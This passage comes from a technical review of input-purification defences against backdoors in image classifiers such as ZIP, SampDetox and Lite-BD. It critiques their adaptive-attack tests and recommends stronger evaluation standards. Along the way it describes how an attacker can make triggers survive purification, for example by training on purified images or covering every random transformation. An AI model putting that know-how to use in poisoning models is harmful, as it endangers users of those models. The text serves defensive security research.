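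| ZIP, greyscale only | 63.26 | 32.91 | 73.52 | 73.80 | 36.22 | 40.71 |

The attacker had used ZIP with both blur and greyscale. When the user did the same, the attack success rate rose to between 75% and 80%, from less than 25% on unpurified images, so a user of this model would be much safer without the purifier.

Purification also lowered accuracy on clean images (CA), from 82.36% to 58.01% with the BadNets classifier. Against ordinary BadNets on CIFAR-10, the same version of ZIP lowered CA by only about three points. Only the poisoned training images had been through ZIP, so the classifier may have learned to treat the appearance of a purified image as a trigger. ZIP would then activate the backdoor on clean images. The share of purified clean images that got the target label would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report it.

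Shi and colleagues conclude that the user can stop the attack by switching to a different transformation, such as blur or greyscale alone. Their results support this for blur but hardly for greyscale, which left an ASR of 73.52% for BadNets. Against Blended, even blur alone had a higher ASR than no purification (28.83% compared with 21.83%), though its PA was also three points higher. ShrinkPad had the lowest ASR for both attacks, perhaps because it least resembles what the attacker prepared for.

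### SampDetox's two adaptive attacks

SampDetox relies on triggers being either fragile or easy to see. Yang and colleagues therefore tried to make two triggers, WaNet's invisible warp and a BadNets patch, more robust by adding noise during training. The table gives ASRs on CIFAR-10, in percent, and *η* is the amount of noise.

| *η* | WaNet, no defence | WaNet, SampDetox | BadNets, no defence | BadNets, SampDetox |
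|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.05 | 5.59 | 99.97 | 2.11 |
| 0.10 | 87.36 | 5.22 | 99.12 | 2.25 |
| 0.20 | 52.53 | 3.13 | 97.12 | 2.16 |
| 0.30 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 82.12 | 2.33 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that SampDetox can defend against adaptive attacks. The WaNet results are weak evidence for that, because the adaptation ruined the attack. Even without a defence, the trigger worked on only 1.36% of images at the highest noise level.

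The BadNets results are better evidence, since the trigger still worked on 82% of undefended images. But the attacker prepared only for noise, and SampDetox also redraws the image with a diffusion model. An attacker who knew the whole method would presumably train on its finished output, as Shi and colleagues did with ZIP.

Both attacks also started from triggers that SampDetox already handled well. An attacker who had read the paper would have started from the composite attack, which often got past SampDetox without being adapted to it.

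### Two papers with no such test

Miah and Bi assume an adversary with full control of training, but they don't test Lite-BD against one who knows the defence. This matters more for Lite-BD than for most purifiers because Lite-BD returns the original image if no label changes. A trigger that survives resizing and the deletion of any single frequency band therefore reaches the model intact.

Li and colleagues make the same assumption about the attacker, and the main text of the BDFirewall paper reports no adaptive test either. They consider BDFirewall's failure against the green-car trigger a minor limitation, because that attack works only on one subclass of images. That restriction might not matter to an attacker who wants a few particular things misclassified.

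### Does randomness raise the attacker's cost?

Designers can reply that the attacker won't know which transformation the user has chosen. Shi and colleagues recommend diverse transformations for this reason, and Lite-BD draws its scale factor at random.

PhysicalBA is the best evidence on this, and it counts against the reply. ShrinkPad's placement is also random, but a small image has only 25 possible positions. Training repeats each poisoned image many times, so the attacker can cover all 25 without knowing which one the user will get.

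Lite-BD also has few possible outcomes, because a 32-pixel image can shrink to at most 31 sizes, and to only ten if the scale factor runs from 0.5 to 0.8. Nobody has published a test of Lite-BD against a model trained on all of these sizes. It is unclear whether the restoration step would make such training harder.

Choosing at random between quite different transformations could work better. As a rough estimate from ZIP's figures, if the user picked one of its three versions with equal probability, the ASR of the adapted BadNets attack would average 57%, compared with 80% against the version the attacker prepared for. That is still high, and this attacker had prepared for only one version. If the attacker can try again, randomness helps them more than it helps the user, because a trigger that works one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

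The user's one real advantage is that the attacker has to finish the backdoor before the user picks a purifier, and the user could pick one that didn't exist when the model was trained. This helps most when an outsider poisoned an honest provider's data. A malicious provider receives every purified image through its API, so it could work out which purifier the user has chosen and update the model so that the backdoor survives it.

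To show that randomness helps, a designer would have to let the attacker train on the full range of transformations, then compare the ASR with that of an equally well-prepared attack on a fixed transformation. The ZIP, SampDetox and Lite-BD papers don't report this comparison.

### What happened with adversarial examples

Researchers used diffusion purification against adversarial examples before they used it against backdoors. Early results looked very good, but stronger tests later lowered them.

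Diffusion purifiers are hard to test because the tester has to calculate how a small change to the input affects the model's answer after many random denoising steps. If the tester gets this calculation wrong, or allows for too little of the randomness, the attack fails and the purifier looks robust.

Backdoor attackers can skip that calculation by running the purifier on their poisoned images and training the model on the purified images. But a weak adaptive test is just as misleading here, as the WaNet results for SampDetox show.

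Designers can also wrongly assume that new attacks will behave like past ones. Pei and colleagues' purifier keeps a suspect picture's low frequencies, because adversarial changes tend to damage these least. An attacker who knew this would have good reason to use low frequencies instead. Zeng and colleagues have already done something similar with backdoors, designing the LF trigger to avoid the high-frequency traces of older triggers. ZIP's designers still gave those traces as one reason to ignore what remains of the trigger after blurring.

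### What can be proved

A certified guarantee would avoid this problem, since it covers every attack within some stated limit, including ones nobody has thought of. The theorems in the ZIP and SampDetox papers don't provide one, because they don't bound how often the model outputs the target label.

One can get a guarantee from SampDetox's formula by adding a standard result, Pinsker's inequality. Suppose a purifier adds noise to the whole picture and afterwards uses only the noisy copy. Let *P*ₚ be the probability that the model then gives the triggered picture the target label, and *P*ᶜ the same probability for the clean picture. Then

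|*P*ₚ − *P*ᶜ| ≤ √(KL / 2)

where KL is the divergence between the two noisy pictures. This holds for any backdoored model and any restoration model, even if the attacker knows both.

The guarantee covers only tiny triggers. To keep the difference below 10 percentage points, KL has to be at most 0.02. After 120 steps of noise, a trigger that changes 25 colour values by one level each meets this limit, but for a 3 × 3 patch that changes each colour value by 100 levels, KL is still about 200. KL is inversely proportional to the square of the noise strength, so the noise would have to be about 100 times stronger to meet the limit for the patch, which would leave nothing of the picture.

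SampDetox doesn't meet the condition, because it goes back to the original picture to look for triggers. Its good results against patches must therefore come from weaknesses in particular backdoored models, and an attacker can try to remove those weaknesses during training.

Certified methods exist for related problems. Yang and colleagues mention CBD, a certified detector that checks whether a model has a backdoor but doesn't clean inputs. Nobody has shown that the provable cleaning methods of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues work on photographs.

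### What a credible test would include

The tester should first state what the attacker knows. In a demanding but realistic test, the attacker knows the transformation and its range, the restoration model, any rule for deciding which images to change, and everything else except the user's random draws. A second test could hide the choice of transformation from the attacker to measure how much that secrecy helps the defence.

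The tester should also put a reasonable amount of effort into the attack. In ZIP's test the attacker tried one simple idea, and it was enough. The tester should start with the triggers that the purifier handles worst, and try other ideas if the first one fails. They should report how many ideas they tried, what share of the training data they poisoned and whether they controlled training.

It helps to check that the adaptation had an effect. Yang and colleagues could have run their adapted triggers against SampDetox's light-noise stage alone. If a trigger can't get past that stage, it hasn't become more robust, so its failure against the full method is expected. The ASR without a defence is a poor check for a trigger trained on purified images, which may work only after purification.

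The backdoored model must still appear normal, so the tester should report its accuracy on clean images before and after purification. The 24-point accuracy loss in ZIP's test might alert a user who had some labelled images, though they would probably attribute the loss to the purifier.

Finally, the tester should measure how visible the trigger is after adaptation. Research on adversarial examples usually limits how much the attacker may change an image, but backdoor papers have no common limit, and almost any purifier will fail if the trigger can cover the whole picture. Yang and colleagues don't report the visibility of their adapted triggers, although their defence depends on robust triggers being easy to see. A test with human inspectors, like the one for WaNet, would measure this better than SSIM. Visibility matters less in services where software submits the images and nobody looks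 at them, because an attacker can then use a trigger that any person would notice.
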